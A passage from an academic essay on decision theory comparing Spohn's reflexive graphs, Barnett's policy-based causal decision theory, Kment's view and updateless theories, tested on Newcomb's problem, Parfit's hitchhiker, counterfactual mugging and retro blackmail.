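Spohn uses versions of the familiar smoking example to show that he doesn't treat every correlation as a reason to act. In reality, smoking causes lung cancer, which is a reason not to smoke. Suppose instead that smoking is harmless and that a gene causes both lung cancer and the desire to smoke. Smokers would still get cancer more often than nonsmokers. But a person with the desire would lose nothing by smoking, because abstaining can't remove the gene. Spohn agrees with other causal theorists that this person should smoke. The gene has the same place in the graph as Eells's X.

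Now suppose there is no such gene and the desire to smoke itself causes cancer, whether or not the person ever smokes. This case has the structure of Spohn's own graph, since a state of mind causes both the act and the cancer. Spohn concludes that a rational person who knew this should not have the desire, and so should not smoke.

This verdict is less convincing than the others. A decision node combines an intention, which deliberation settles, with desires that people mostly have before they start deliberating. Someone who decides against a cigarette still has the craving, so if the craving causes the cancer, abstaining will not help. Deciding differently can change a side effect only if the side effect depends on the intention, or on something else that deliberation can alter. It can change what the cerebroscope detects, because the cerebroscope reads intentions. It would not change the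 judgment of a driver who looked only for signs of selfishness, since the hitchhiker could decide to pay and remain just as selfish.

### How an arrow comes to point backwards in time

An agent with a reflexive graph can convert it into an ordinary decision graph and then compare acts in the usual way. To convert it in Newcomb's problem, the agent deletes the decision node and then cuts any arrows that lead into the act.

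After the deletion, Take and Prediction are still correlated, because the deleted variable caused both. The smaller graph therefore needs an arrow between them. Normally the arrow runs from the earlier variable to the later one, here from Prediction to Take. But the agent would then cut this arrow, since it leads into the act, and the graph would no longer show the decision's influence on the prediction.

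Spohn changes the rule so that the new arrow always starts from the act, even if the decision's other effect came first. The reduced graph then has an arrow from Take to Prediction, which the agent doesn't cut. He argues that the timing of a side effect should make no difference. If the predictor wrote down the prediction an hour after the act, but still based it only on the decision, the normal rule would produce the same arrow, and the agent would keep it. In both versions one decision has two effects, so Spohn thinks both should have the same reduced graph.

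When a graph omits variables, an arrow between two nodes may only record that an omitted variable caused both. The arrow from the act to the prediction is of this kind, although it looks like backward causation because the act comes after the prediction. Forcing the agent's hand towards one box would have no effect on the prediction, because the movement would not have come from the agent's decision.

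The same procedure gives a different result for Eells's graph. Deleting Decision leaves an arrow from X to Take, which the agent cuts because it leads into the act. Nothing then connects Take with Prediction, so taking both boxes is better. The smoking gene case works the same way. A correlation between an act and some other event therefore affects Spohn's recommendations only if the agent's own decision produces it.

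Spohn's argument about timing is not decisive on its own, because a critic could also treat the early and late predictions alike by removing the arrow in both cases. The full graph better supports the backward arrow, because there the decision does influence the prediction. Spohn considers his theory causal because every arrow in that graph represents ordinary causation. But standard CDT compares the effects of acts, whereas Spohn compares the effects of decisions. When the two rankings differ, he holds that only the ranking of decisions is rational.

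It is harder to say exactly what the agent is comparing. Barnett complains that the values of a decision node are opaque, since each is a whole decision situation rather than something simple like "pay". Spohn also requires agents to be certain which decision situation they are in, so the first decision node has one value with probability 1. Barnett notes that Spohn says little about the alternatives. Spohn answers the worry about certainty by saying that agents make the comparison in the reduced graph, which contains neither the decision node nor the certainty about it.

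### A reflexive graph for the hitchhiker

Spohn does not discuss Parfit's hitchhiker, and the graph below is an extension of his theory rather than part of it. Suppose the hitchhiker decides whether to pay while still talking to the driver in the desert. The arrows are:

- Decision → Reading → Ride → Value
- Decision → Pay → Value

Decision replaces the Disposition node of the ordinary graph, and there is no longer an arrow from Ride to Pay. That arrow showed that only someone who reaches town can pay, but Spohn allows an act node to have only its decision node as a parent. We can instead express this fact by defining Pay as what the hitchhiker does with the fare if they reach town, and setting Value to 0 whenever there is no ride, whatever Pay is. This keeps the original payoffs, but Pay is no longer purely a physical act, because a hitchhiker whom the driver leaves behind never carries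 it out.

With a driver who is right 99% of the time, the earlier figures of 989,010 for payers and 10,000 for refusers now measure the effects of a choice the hitchhiker is making. Deleting the decision node leaves an arrow from Pay back to Reading, and paying has the same advantage in the reduced graph.

If the hitchhiker decides only in town, the graph looks more like Eells's. Disposition is again the common cause of the reading and the decision. Ride also has an arrow to Decision, because the hitchhiker knows about the ride when choosing.

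| When the hitchhiker decides | Arrows | Value of deciding to pay | Value of deciding to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the desert, before the reading | Decision → Reading → Ride → Value; Decision → Pay → Value | 989,010 | 10,000 |
| In town, after the ride | Disposition → Reading → Ride → Value; Disposition → Decision → Pay → Value; Ride → Decision | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The backward arrow favours one-boxing when Newcomb's box is still closed, but it doesn't favour paying once the passenger is in town. The passenger already knows the driver's reading, so the arrow from Pay to Reading makes no difference and refusing is better by 1,000. The theory therefore supports paying only if the hitchhiker evaluates the decision with the beliefs they had in the desert. Barnett suspects that Spohn's theory is equivalent to his own, which ignores some of what the agent has observed, but he finds it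 unclear how Spohn would treat cases that depend on such observations.

The hitchhiker's situation also differs from the toxin puzzle. The scientist in that puzzle pays for an intention, and Spohn says that someone who firmly intends to drink has earned the money even if they then can't swallow the toxin. The driver gains nothing if the hitchhiker decides to pay but then doesn't.

### Deciding again at the cash machine

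Spohn reports that people usually met his conclusions with disbelief, and his 2003 paper includes a dialogue with an imaginary opponent. The opponent asks whether a person with the toxin in front of them would be better off not drinking it. Spohn's spokesman admits that the person can decide again, and that refusing would then maximise expected utility, but says they shouldn't decide again. He and the opponent apply the same rule and disagree only about when the decision takes place. The spokesman argues that people can choose when to decide, and that in this case they do better by deciding early.

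This also suggests an answer to Parfit, since on Spohn's view rational people can sometimes be self-denying. The opponent in the dialogue suggests asking a friend to give back the $10,000 if the person doesn't drink. The spokesman replies that he doesn't need to protect himself against his own rationality. He may need protection against weakness of will, but he considers that a separate problem.

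The reply is convincing while the hitchhiker is still in the desert, but in town it is too late to choose when to decide. A passenger who decided in the desert to pay can still ask whether to stick to that decision, which would cost them 1,000. Spohn could say that anyone who asks this had never fully decided. If so, an accurate driver would have left most such people behind. But this is a point about what counts as a decision, and it doesn't give a passenger who is already in town and asking the question any reason to pay.

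One commenter on the LessWrong post *Reflexive decision theory is an unsolved problem* objects that Spohn gives no argument that people can commit themselves in advance. In the commenter's view, an earlier commitment is only a suggestion to the later self, who still has to choose. Another commenter answers with a short computer program that checks whether it has already stored a decision for its present situation and deliberates only if it finds none. The program shows that an agent could have the early graph, because its stored decision would cause the later act. People may sometimes work similarly. But someone who can reopen the question needs a reason not to, and this problem doesn't arise for the program because it never reopens a stored decision.

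Spohn's 2012 paper doesn't say in general whose point of view should prevail when an agent's situation changes between decisions. He writes that he doesn't know the right decision rule for such cases and thinks nobody does. He doesn't need one for the toxin puzzle or Newcomb's problem, since his graphs for them contain a single decision, and the same is true of the hitchhiker who decides in the desert. *Reflective choice* (Spohn 2025) proposes a general rule that relies on the agent's own assessment of which changes in their decision situation are for the better.

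That rule might not favour paying. In his project application, Spohn says that learning usually gives people a better point of view and forgetting a worse one. The main change between the desert and the town is that the passenger learns the driver gave them the ride. If learning this improves their point of view, the passenger seems better placed to judge in town, and from that point of view refusing is better. Spohn would have to explain why the less informed view from the desert should still determine whether they pay.

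### Committed without having thought about it

An agent in Newcomb's problem may first hear about the boxes after the predictor has filled them, too late for an early decision in the usual sense. Spohn suggests that such an agent may have been "committed to one-box all along" and discovers this by deliberating. He admits this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account of Newcomb's problem, but insists his account of the toxin puzzle doesn't depend on it.

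A hitchhiker who discusses the fare with the driver doesn't depend on it either, because they have time to decide before the driver does. But suppose the driver finds the hitchhiker unconscious, judges from the hitchhiker's diary that they would pay, and takes them to town. The hitchhiker wakes up there and hears about the fare for the first time. To recommend paying, Spohn would have to say that the hitchhiker was already committed to paying before they passed out.

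Spohn defends the idea by comparing commitments with beliefs. Most people believe that there are no wild polar bears in Africa, although they may never have considered the question. He also thinks that when people reflect on what to do, they often find that they had already decided. The predictor only needs to have observed that the agent is generally rational, and to infer that they will do what rationality requires here, even if it has never seen them think about boxes.

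The comparison with beliefs is imperfect, because people who know where polar bears live all give the same answer about Africa, whereas people who understand Newcomb's problem disagree about what to do. Spohn himself defended taking both boxes for more than twenty years. A predictor who studied him then would have seen a rational man committed to maximising expected utility, and would have had good reason to leave the opaque box empty. General rationality commits a person to one-boxing only if Spohn's theory of rationality is correct, so the supposed commitment isn't independent evidence for the theory.

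A driver who relies on a diary raises a further difficulty about causation, because a long-standing feature of the hitchhiker's character then influences the driver's reading. The graph could treat that feature as an earlier cause of the decision or as the decision itself. If it is an earlier cause, the graph is Eells's and the hitchhiker should refuse to pay. To recommend paying, Spohn has to treat the feature as the decision, even though the hitchhiker never made one in the ordinary sense. Another option is to drop the claim about an early decision and let the agent choose the feature directly, as a policy.

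## What if the agent chooses a policy that it has had all along?

Barnett builds a causal theory around standing features like the one the hitchhiker's diary reveals, and calls these features policies. His policy-based causal decision theory keeps the graph an ordinary causal reasoner could draw and changes only which node the agent intervenes on.

### Moving the intervention upstream

A policy is a rule that assigns an act to every decision problem the agent may face. Barnett needs only the part that covers the present problem, so he treats two policies as the same if they recommend the same act in it. For a problem D and an act a, the policy node can take the value π(D, a), which means "be the kind of agent that takes act a in problem D". He assumes that an agent with this policy is certain to perform the act. The agent then chooses the act with the highest value of

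EU(a) = Σ Cr(o | do(Policy = π(D, a))) · U(o),

where Cr is the agent's degree of belief. In the CDT formula, the intervention was do(Act = a).

For Newcomb's problem, Barnett borrows the design of his graph from Yudkowsky and Soares, who call the top node "Predisposition":

- Policy → Prediction → Box → Outcome
- Policy → Act → Outcome

Another node feeds into Prediction so that the prediction can be wrong. Let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is full. The table shows how the choice of node changes the expected values.

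| Node on which the agent intervenes | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1,000,000p | 1,000,000p + 1,000 |
| Policy, with a predictor who is never wrong | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Policy, with a predictor who is right 99% of the time | 990,000 | 11,000 |

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) draws a similar distinction. It pairs each decision variable with a "decision rule variable" and defines a policy as the agent's decision rules taken together.

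The last row of the table matches the figures for EDT, but the two theories differ when the correlation between an act and an outcome doesn't run through the policy. In Barnett's version of the smoking gene case, a lesion replaces the gene. The lesion is upstream of the policy, so intervening on the policy doesn't change the lesion, and the agent should smoke.

A blackmail case with an infallible predictor shows the same difference. A homeowner hears a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage. A psychologist finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter that explains the scheme. He sends the letter if there are no termites and she would pay, or if there are termites and she wouldn't. Once the letter arrives, paying would prove that the house has no termites, so an evidential reasoner pays. Barnett's reasoner refuses, because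 her policy affects whether she gets a letter but not whether she has termites. If t is the probability of termites, a policy of paying costs 1,000,000t + 1,000(1 − t) on average, and a policy of refusing costs 1,000,000t.

### Choosing to have been a one-boxer

An obvious objection is that nobody can now choose a policy that is already in place. By the time the agent faces the boxes, she may have had her policy for years, and it seems as much outside her control as the prediction. Barnett attributes a similar view to the causal decision theorist James Joyce. On Joyce's view, the agent may well wish she had a one-boxer's options, but whichever type she is, the prediction is fixed and taking both boxes is better.

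Barnett replies that a policy is only a collection of pairs, each matching a problem with an act. If the agent is free to choose her act in this problem, she is free to choose between the policies that match the problem with one act and those that match it with another. Taking one box therefore also means "choosing to have been" the kind of agent who takes one box. Barnett admits that a defender of CDT could accept this and still hold that the effects of the policy are irrelevant to the decision.

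The reply works if a policy is just an abstract list. Someone who orders tea today makes it true that yesterday she was going to order tea today, but she doesn't influence the past. But Barnett's policy node affects the predictor, so it has to be something physical, such as an arrangement of neurons that existed when the predictor examined the agent. Ordering tea doesn't rearrange yesterday's neurons, although it may show how they were arranged. In Barnett's graph, too, the arrow runs from Policy to Act.

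An agent who uses Barnett's formula works out what different physical states in her past would have caused, rather than what her present choice will cause. She then acts as the best of those states would have made her act. This procedure is coherent and uses only causal arrows, but it lacks an argument that this is the right thing for an agent to work out. Barnett relies on the intuition that a rational agent who knows the prediction will match her choice, whatever it is, should take this into account. He doesn't rely on the fact that one-boxers end up richer, because he agrees with Joyce that this comparison ignores the agent's own point of view.

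### How far back does the choice reach?

A theory that lets agents choose something in their past must specify how far back they can choose. In a deterministic universe, the initial state and the laws of nature together fix every later policy. If the policy node represented whatever determines the agent's policy, it could represent the initial state of the universe, as the philosopher Hilary Greaves pointed out to Barnett. The agent would then be choosing all of history, including who has lesions and termites.

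Barnett proposes that the policy node stands for the earliest physical thing that faithfully implements or represents the agent's decision procedure. For an AI system, this is its original source code, which could be a file or some notes on a napkin, as long as it led causally to the system that now runs it. For a human being, it is some collection of neurons. The initial state of the universe doesn't qualify, because it doesn't implement or represent the procedure, even though someone could infer the procedure from it. The agent's designer doesn't qualify either. An AI system can treat its original code as open to choice, but not the researcher who wrote it. Both the designer and the early universe are upstream of the policy node, so intervening on the node doesn't change them.

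Under determinism, the same early universe and the same laws of nature can produce only one policy. To imagine a different policy arising from the same early universe, the agent has to imagine a small breach of those laws. Ordinary CDT often needs a similar breach just before the act, and Barnett in effect moves it back to when the procedure first existed.

This placement is fairly clear for a program with one original file, but much less clear for a person, whose habits of choice form gradually. Barnett himself raises the problem that if the lesion helps to make someone a smoker, it could arguably count as part of her policy, and the theory would then imply that she shouldn't smoke. He thinks the lesion is intuitively only an influence on the policy, but admits that where to draw the line in general seems "worryingly arbitrary".

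### Holding the past fixed when it settles the act

A theory that gives agents no control over the past doesn't need this distinction. Kment argues in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that people should hold fixed every fact that their decision doesn't causally affect, including past events and the laws of nature. Under determinism, these facts allow only one act, so an agent who considers any other act has to imagine that some of the facts are different. Kment thinks ordinary CDT handles this badly, and illustrates the problem with a bet devised by Arif Ahmed.

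The agent is certain that determinism is true and can either raise an arm or keep it down. The payoffs depend on what yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together determined.

| | The past settled that the arm stays down | The past settled that the arm goes up |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the arm | +$10 | −$1 |
| Keep it down | +$1 | −$10 |

Raising the arm is $9 better in each column, so CDT recommends raising it. But an agent who raises the arm is certain to lose $1, and one who keeps it down is certain to win $1. Kment agrees with Ahmed that the arm should stay down. He proposes evaluating each act on the assumption that the unaffected facts allow it.

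Kment proves that an agent who is certain that these facts determine the act should then follow EDT, and that an agent who is certain they don't should follow CDT. An agent who is uncertain should use a weighted average of the two. Suppose that the predictor in Newcomb's problem is 99% reliable and that the agent thinks the opaque box equally likely to be full or empty. If the agent is certain that the past determines the choice, the values are the same as under EDT, and taking one box is better. If the agent is certain that it doesn't, taking one box is worth $500,000 and taking both is worth $501,000.

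Critics object that the recommendation jumps suddenly. An agent who is certain that the past made one of the acts 99.99% likely, but not inevitable, should take both boxes, whereas an agent who is certain that the past made one of them inevitable should take only one. Kment replies that a relevant probability jumps too. On the assumption that the past allows one-boxing, the probability of a full box is 0.5 for the first agent and 0.99 for the second. This explains the jump, but a tiny difference in belief still reverses the recommendation.

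People who are unsure about determinism don't face the jump, but even a low probability of determinism can be enough to favour taking one box. Suppose an agent considers both acts equally likely and thinks the predictor is 99% reliable whether or not determinism is true. Kment's weighted average then favours one box if the agent gives determinism a probability above about 0.2%.

Joyce responds differently to bets like Ahmed's. He thinks that agents whose acts are already determined face no real choice, so they should evaluate their options on the assumption that the past leaves them open. Kment doubts this, because the past might determine an act by determining that the agent genuinely decides to perform it. Kment also describes a choice between two other bets. Betting on determinism wins $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise. Betting against it wins $1 if determinism is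 false and loses $1,000,000 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, even someone who is almost sure of determinism should bet against it, because that bet pays $1 more if the future is open.

Kment and Barnett can both recommend taking one box in a deterministic world, but Kment's agent only assumes that the past allowed her act, and doesn't choose anything in it. This assumption applies to lesions and termites as well as policies. If she is certain of determinism, then under Kment's rule she should pay the psychologist who wrote about the termites, and give up smoking if smoking would be evidence of a lesion. The rule doesn't give the hitchhiker a reason to pay in town, because EDT, CDT and any average of the two all recommend refusing once the ride is known.

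Barnett doesn't discuss Ahmed's bet, but what his theory recommends seems to depend on how old the policy is. If the policy already existed at the moment the bet is about, intervening on it changes the state of the universe at that moment, so the agent should keep the arm down and win $1. If the bet is about an earlier moment, the intervention doesn't change the state at that moment, so the agent should raise the arm and is certain to lose $1. Barnett's limit on how far back a choice reaches avoids giving agents control over the early universe, but it also leaves them open to losing bets about it.

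### One algorithm on a whiteboard, or two designers

Barnett tests his placement on a prisoner's dilemma between two agents who reason in exactly the same way. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. Barnett thinks that this description leaves out something important, namely why the two agents are alike, and he gives two possible histories:

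- **One algorithm:** A professor writes a precise decision algorithm on a whiteboard, and two students each build an agent that follows it.
- **Two designers:** The professor writes only "Design an agent employing your favourite decision theory". The students work separately and happen to implement the same algorithm.

In the case with one algorithm, the writing on the whiteboard is the earliest representation of the procedure, so it is the policy node, and both acts are downstream of it. An intervention on the policy therefore changes both acts. Cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting is worth $1,000, so the agent should cooperate.

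In the case with two designers, the professor's instruction doesn't specify a procedure. Each designer sets their own agent's policy node, and the instruction is upstream of both nodes, so intervening on one agent's policy doesn't change the other's. If the other agent cooperates with probability q, cooperating is worth 1,000,000q and defecting is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. The agent should defect, even if it is certain that the other agent will do the same.

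Barnett defends the distinction by pointing out that the two designers could have preferred different theories, whereas students who faithfully copy the same algorithm could not have produced different agents. But from each agent's point of view the cases are very similar, because in both the other agent reliably makes the same choice. Barnett objects that ordinary CDT ignores this kind of reliability in Newcomb's problem, yet his own theory ignores it when the designers work separately. He could consistently reply that he counts only the reliable correlations that an earlier policy produces, but then the agent's choice depends on a history that it may know nothing about.

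The distinction also matters for how the driver predicts. A driver who reads the hitchhiker's face responds to an effect of the policy. Another driver might ignore the hitchhiker and rely on the fact that nearly everyone from a certain school pays. If the school influences the policy but isn't affected by it, intervening on the policy doesn't change this driver's prediction. On Barnett's theory, the hitchhiker then gains nothing by paying, however accurate the driver is.

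### Blackmail from the original source code

Timing also matters for causal agents that can rewrite themselves. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein 2014) describes an agent that will play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. A causal agent would turn itself into a cooperator before the copying, because the copy would inherit the change, but not afterward, when the change would no longer affect the copy.

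In their retro blackmail problem, the copying happens earlier, at the beginning of the agent's existence. A researcher has the original source code of a wealthy AI system and can release a virus that would cost the researcher and the system $150 million each. The system can stop the virus only by paying the researcher $100 million. The researcher will release the virus only if confident that the system will pay. After the researcher gets the code, but before the researcher decides whether to release the virus, the system has a chance to rewrite itself so that it will never pay. The researcher knows about this chance and allows for it when predicting whether the system will pay.

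Let p be the probability the system assigns to the researcher releasing the virus. An ordinary causal reasoner treats p as fixed, because the researcher is studying a copy that the system can no longer affect. Barnett calculates that rewriting itself is then worth −150p million dollars and staying the same is worth −100p million, so the system stays the same. Soares and Fallenstein point out that if the system were certain to face the blackmail, it would even pay $49 million to avoid being changed.

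They consider whether choosing policies would help. It does in a simpler version, in which the researcher predicts from a copy of the agent's code but the problem doesn't begin in the agent's past. An agent that chooses the best policy before taking the blackmail into account refuses to pay, so the researcher leaves it alone. But they say that a causal agent of this kind still pays in retro blackmail, because from the moment it exists, its choices can't affect what the researcher learns from the original code.

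Barnett disagrees, because on his theory the original code is the policy node. The graph has the same shape as the one for Newcomb's problem:

- Policy → Copy → Blackmail → Outcome
- Policy → Act → Outcome

A policy of paying leads to blackmail and costs $100 million, while refusing costs nothing because the researcher foresees the refusal and never releases the virus. The system should therefore refuse, and should rewrite itself if it gets the chance. Barnett thinks it is incoherent to say that the original code reflects the agent's decision but deny that the agent chooses that code when it chooses a policy.

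The charge of incoherence seems too strong. The code can reflect the decision because it caused the decision, which doesn't mean that the decision affects the code. Soares and Fallenstein consider what an agent can cause once it exists, while Barnett considers what a different original program would have caused. Each calculation is correct for the node it uses. Barnett's agent does better, but by treating its original code as open even though its choice doesn't affect that code. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that the agent should instead intervene on its algorithm's output, which is a logical node rather than a physical one.

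The hitchhiker's problem doesn't require such an early node. The driver reads the hitchhiker, who already exists, so a policy node at any time before the reading can influence it. Someone could therefore reject Barnett's account of retro blackmail and still accept a policy node for the hitchhiker.

### Is this Spohn's theory in another form?

Barnett suspects that his theory and Spohn's are equivalent because, in both, the agent controls whatever causes both the act and the prediction. The theories agree about Newcomb's problem but locate this common cause differently. Spohn places the agent at the first decision node, in a state of mind the agent is aware of when choosing. Barnett's node can be a file that existed before the agent had any state of mind. In retro blackmail, Spohn could recommend refusing only if the agent counted as already committed when the researcher took the code.

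Barnett's own reservation about the equivalence is that his theory ignores anything the agent observes between the time of the policy and the time of the act. The hitchhiker learns about the ride during this period.

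## Should the hitchhiker in town use the knowledge of having been rescued?

On Barnett's theory, the hitchhiker chooses a policy rather than an act, but this alone does not give them a reason to pay. By the time they choose, they know the driver gave them the ride, and if they use that knowledge, refusing is still better by 1,000. To recommend paying, a causal theory must also require the hitchhiker to set that knowledge aside.

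### One graph, two answers

We can replace Disposition with Policy in the hitchhiker's original graph and keep the same arrows. The policy is either to pay or to refuse on reaching town, and the driver reads it correctly 99% of the time. If the passenger evaluates each policy without using the knowledge that they got the ride, the expected values are the ones calculated earlier for payers and refusers, 989,010 for paying and 10,000 for refusing, so paying is much better.

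Now suppose the passenger conditions on the ride. They need P(o | do(Policy), Ride = yes), which means setting the policy, working out everything that could follow, and then discarding the cases in which the driver leaves. For a payer, all the remaining cases are worth 999,000. For a refuser, only one case in a hundred remains, but it is worth 1,000,000, and after the discarding it has probability 1:

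(0.01 × 1,000,000) / 0.01 = 1,000,000

Once the passenger conditions on having been given the ride, refusing to pay is worth 1,000,000 and paying is worth 999,000, just as when the passenger was choosing an act. A policy of refusing is bad because people who have it usually stay in the desert, and conditioning on the ride removes those cases from the comparison.

If the driver is never wrong, no refuser gets a ride, so the fraction becomes zero divided by zero and the formula gives no value for refusing. Intervening with do(Ride = yes) would make refusing worth 1,000,000 again, but that intervention fits a driver acting under orders, and this one chose to give the ride. Ordinary CDT avoids the problem because the ride is not an effect of the act, so the passenger can hold it fixed however accurate the driver is.

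### Barnett's veil of ignorance

Under Barnett's rule, which he calls a veil of ignorance, the agent should ignore observations made between the policy and the act. She should treat each observed fact as still a matter of chance, even when she knows how it turned out. The hitchhiker therefore compares an expected value of 989,010 for paying with 10,000 for refusing. She pays, and a driver who can foresee this gives her the ride.

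The agent remembers what she has seen. A policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, so she needs her observation to know which part of the policy applies. Academian and Heighn similarly describe an updateless agent, which picks the best policy without conditioning on what it has since observed. Its best policy includes paying the driver when it sees the city. What the passenger sees therefore determines what they do, but not which policy they judge best.

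The older the agent's policy is, the more the rule requires her to ignore. An AI system whose policy node is its original source code would have to ignore everything it has ever observed.

### A coin that has already landed

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009) describes a case in which the rule has an awkward consequence. Omega, an honest being that can predict people's choices, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on tails. The coin has landed tails, and the agent first hears about the game when Omega asks for the money, so they had no chance to bind themselves beforehand. Before the toss, a policy of paying had an expected value of $4,950 and a policy of refusing was worth nothing, but now paying just costs the agent $100.

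Barnett uses a version called the Curious Benefactor, in which a psychologist flips a coin. On tails, the psychologist asks for $5. On heads, the psychologist pays $1,000,000 to people who would have handed over the $5 on tails. Causal and evidential reasoners both condition on tails and keep the $5. Under Barnett's rule, the agent treats the coin as if it could still land either way. A policy of giving is worth $499,997.50 and a policy of refusing is worth nothing, so she gives the psychologist $5 and gets nothing back.

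Giving money to the psychologist is harder to accept than paying the driver, because the passenger has already had the ride. The person who gives the psychologist money has received nothing and never will. The only person who could have benefited is a nonexistent version of them who saw the coin land heads.

Barnett considers whether a dishonest psychologist could exploit the rule by tossing the coin until it lands tails and only then describing the game. He replies that this would be a different decision problem, because the million would never be on offer, and his theory would recommend refusing. He has less to say to the objection that only the actual world matters. He admits that he sees "no compelling argument" for paying in this case, but accepts the result anyway. His argument for the rule comes from Parfit's hitchhiker, where ignoring the observation lets the agent give the driver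 a credible assurance.

But the hitchhiker's case supports a narrower rule equally well, on which agents ignore only those observations that their own policy influenced and condition on everything else. The passenger's policy influenced whether the driver offered the ride, so the passenger ignores the ride and pays. The person facing the psychologist takes tails as given and keeps the $5, because her policy had no effect on the coin toss. This rule would be a smaller departure from ordinary CDT, which already lets agents condition on facts that their act can't affect. Its disadvantage is that an agent who knew about the game before the toss would want to bind herself to paying, but under this rule she would refuse to pay after seeing tails. Barnett's rule avoids this conflict, but someone who finds only the hitchhiker's case persuasive has no reason to adopt a rule that broad.

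### When knowing more makes the agent poorer

*Counterfactual Mugging* depends on an extraordinary predictor, but *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes an equivalent game without one. Alice draws a card that is either high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is high, and Alice loses p² dollars. Bob also loses money, under a scoring rule that makes it best for him to state his probability honestly.

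Suppose the two cards are equally likely and Bob knows Alice's habits. If she never shows her card, he says 0.5 and she loses 25 cents every time. When she draws a low card, she could avoid losing anything by showing it. But if she always shows low cards, Bob will conclude that any card she hides is high, and she will lose a dollar whenever she draws a high one. Her average loss rises to 50 cents. To do better on average, Alice has to hide a low card and lose 25 cents, so that she loses less when she draws a high one.

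To do this, Bob only has to know Alice well, as the driver knows the hitchhiker. The example makes it more plausible that ignoring an observation can be sensible, though it may appeal to us partly because people usually play cards more than once. In repeated play, even a causal reasoner would keep low cards secret to protect future rounds. In a single round, Alice looking at a low card is in much the same position as the person whom Omega asks for $100.

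Yudkowsky and Soares have a more general argument. Economists commonly hold that a fully rational agent should never expect new information to make her worse off. An agent who chooses policies but conditions on what she sees violates this principle. If such a hitchhiker had to choose a policy without finding out whether the driver had stopped, she would choose to pay and could expect 989,010. If she will find out first, she will refuse and can expect only 10,000. In the desert, she would therefore give as much as 979,010 to avoid finding out. An agent who ignores the observation anyway would give nothing to avoid it.

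A critic can reply that the hitchhiker is worse off because the driver foresees how they will use the information, not because the information itself does damage. Negotiators and card players are often better off when others know they lack some piece of information, but this does not normally show that they should disregard it once they have it.

### Mechanised causal graphs

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, by MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, separates choosing a policy from deciding to ignore observations. A mechanised graph has object-level variables for the events in the story, such as the ride and the payment. Each of these also has a mechanism variable, which sets how it responds to its object-level causes. The mechanism for the payment is the hitchhiker's decision rule, which specifies what they do if they reach town. The mechanism for the reading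 is the driver's way of judging people. Since the driver's judgement tracks the hitchhiker's rule, an arrow runs from the rule to the driver's mechanism. This arrow explains the correlation between the reading and the payment, so the graph no longer needs a separate node for the hitchhiker's disposition.

Write D for the act, D̃ for the decision rule, Obs for what the agent has observed and E[U] for expected utility. CDT and its updateless version then calculate:

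- CDT: E[U | do(D = d), Obs]
- Updateless CDT: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

The formulas differ in that updateless CDT intervenes on the rule instead of the act and drops the observation. MacDermott and colleagues argue that an agent needs both changes to do what it would have wanted to precommit to. The hitchhiker's figures confirm this for a causal reasoner. In the table, p is the probability that the passenger would assign to getting the ride if they ignored that it had happened.

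| | Passenger uses the fact of the ride | Passenger ignores the fact of the ride |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses an act | pay 999,000; refuse 1,000,000 | pay 999,000p; refuse 1,000,000p |
| Chooses a decision rule | pay 999,000; refuse 1,000,000 | pay 989,010; refuse 10,000 |

Ignoring the ride does not help a passenger who is still choosing an act, because intervening on the act leaves the probability of the ride at p whether or not the passenger pays. Paying wins only if the passenger both ignores the ride and chooses a rule. MacDermott and colleagues add that it is hard to construct a reasonable problem in which choosing a rule while using one's observations gives a different answer from choosing an act. They therefore prefer the name "updatelessness" to "policy selection".

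They also describe how an experimenter could in principle measure the quantities in each formula. For CDT, the experimenter would find people similar to the agent and randomly assign each an act, in a way that no predictor could foresee. For updateless CDT, the experimenter would randomly assign decision rules instead. In the hitchhiker case, the CDT experiment takes place at the cash machine, and the people told to pay end up 1,000 poorer than the others. The updateless experiment has to start in the desert, before the driver arrives, and the people assigned the paying rule end up 979,010 richer on average. Both experiments measure ordinary causal effects, but a passenger at the cash machine more closely resembles the subjects of the CDT experiment, since the time for assigning rules has passed.

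### Six theories

MacDermott and colleagues classify theories by how they connect a choice with its outcomes and by whether they use observations. Evidential theories condition on the choice. Causal theories intervene on it in a graph of physical causes. Functional theories intervene on it in a graph with logical nodes, which stand for the output of a decision procedure wherever anyone carries it out. Each type has an "updateful" version, which uses the agent's observations, and an updateless version, which does not. The table's last column gives each theory's verdict on a prisoner's dilemma between two agents with identical source code.

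| Theory | Uses observations? | Newcomb's problem | Transparent Newcomb problem | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | yes | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | yes | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful functional theory | yes | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | no | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | no | one box | one box | defect |
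| Functional decision theory | no | one box | one box | cooperate |

In the transparent Newcomb problem, the three theories that use observations recommend taking both boxes and the three that don't recommend taking one, whether they are evidential, causal or functional. Parfit's hitchhiker has the same structure, so the theories should divide the same way there. A theory based only on physical causes can therefore recommend paying the driver, provided it doesn't use the hitchhiker's knowledge of having been rescued.

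Logical nodes matter in the twin prisoner's dilemma. A physical intervention on one agent's decision rule does not change its twin's rule, so updateless CDT defects. (Barnett's theory is a kind of updateless CDT, but it can recommend cooperating when both agents descend from one written algorithm, because it places the policy node further back.)

### Choosing by one's initial beliefs

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, proposes another way to set observations aside, which he calls cohesive decision theory. It evaluates policies by the beliefs the agent started with. He defines a decision problem as the agent's current credences, or degrees of belief, together with their current utilities and the acts available to them. A comprehensive strategy assigns an available act to every possible decision problem. The cohesive expected utility of a strategy S is

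CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w),

where w ranges over possible worlds, and ic and iu are the agent's initial credences and initial utilities. The colon is a placeholder that allows both an evidential and a causal version of the theory. The agent finds the best strategy and performs the act that it assigns to the present problem.

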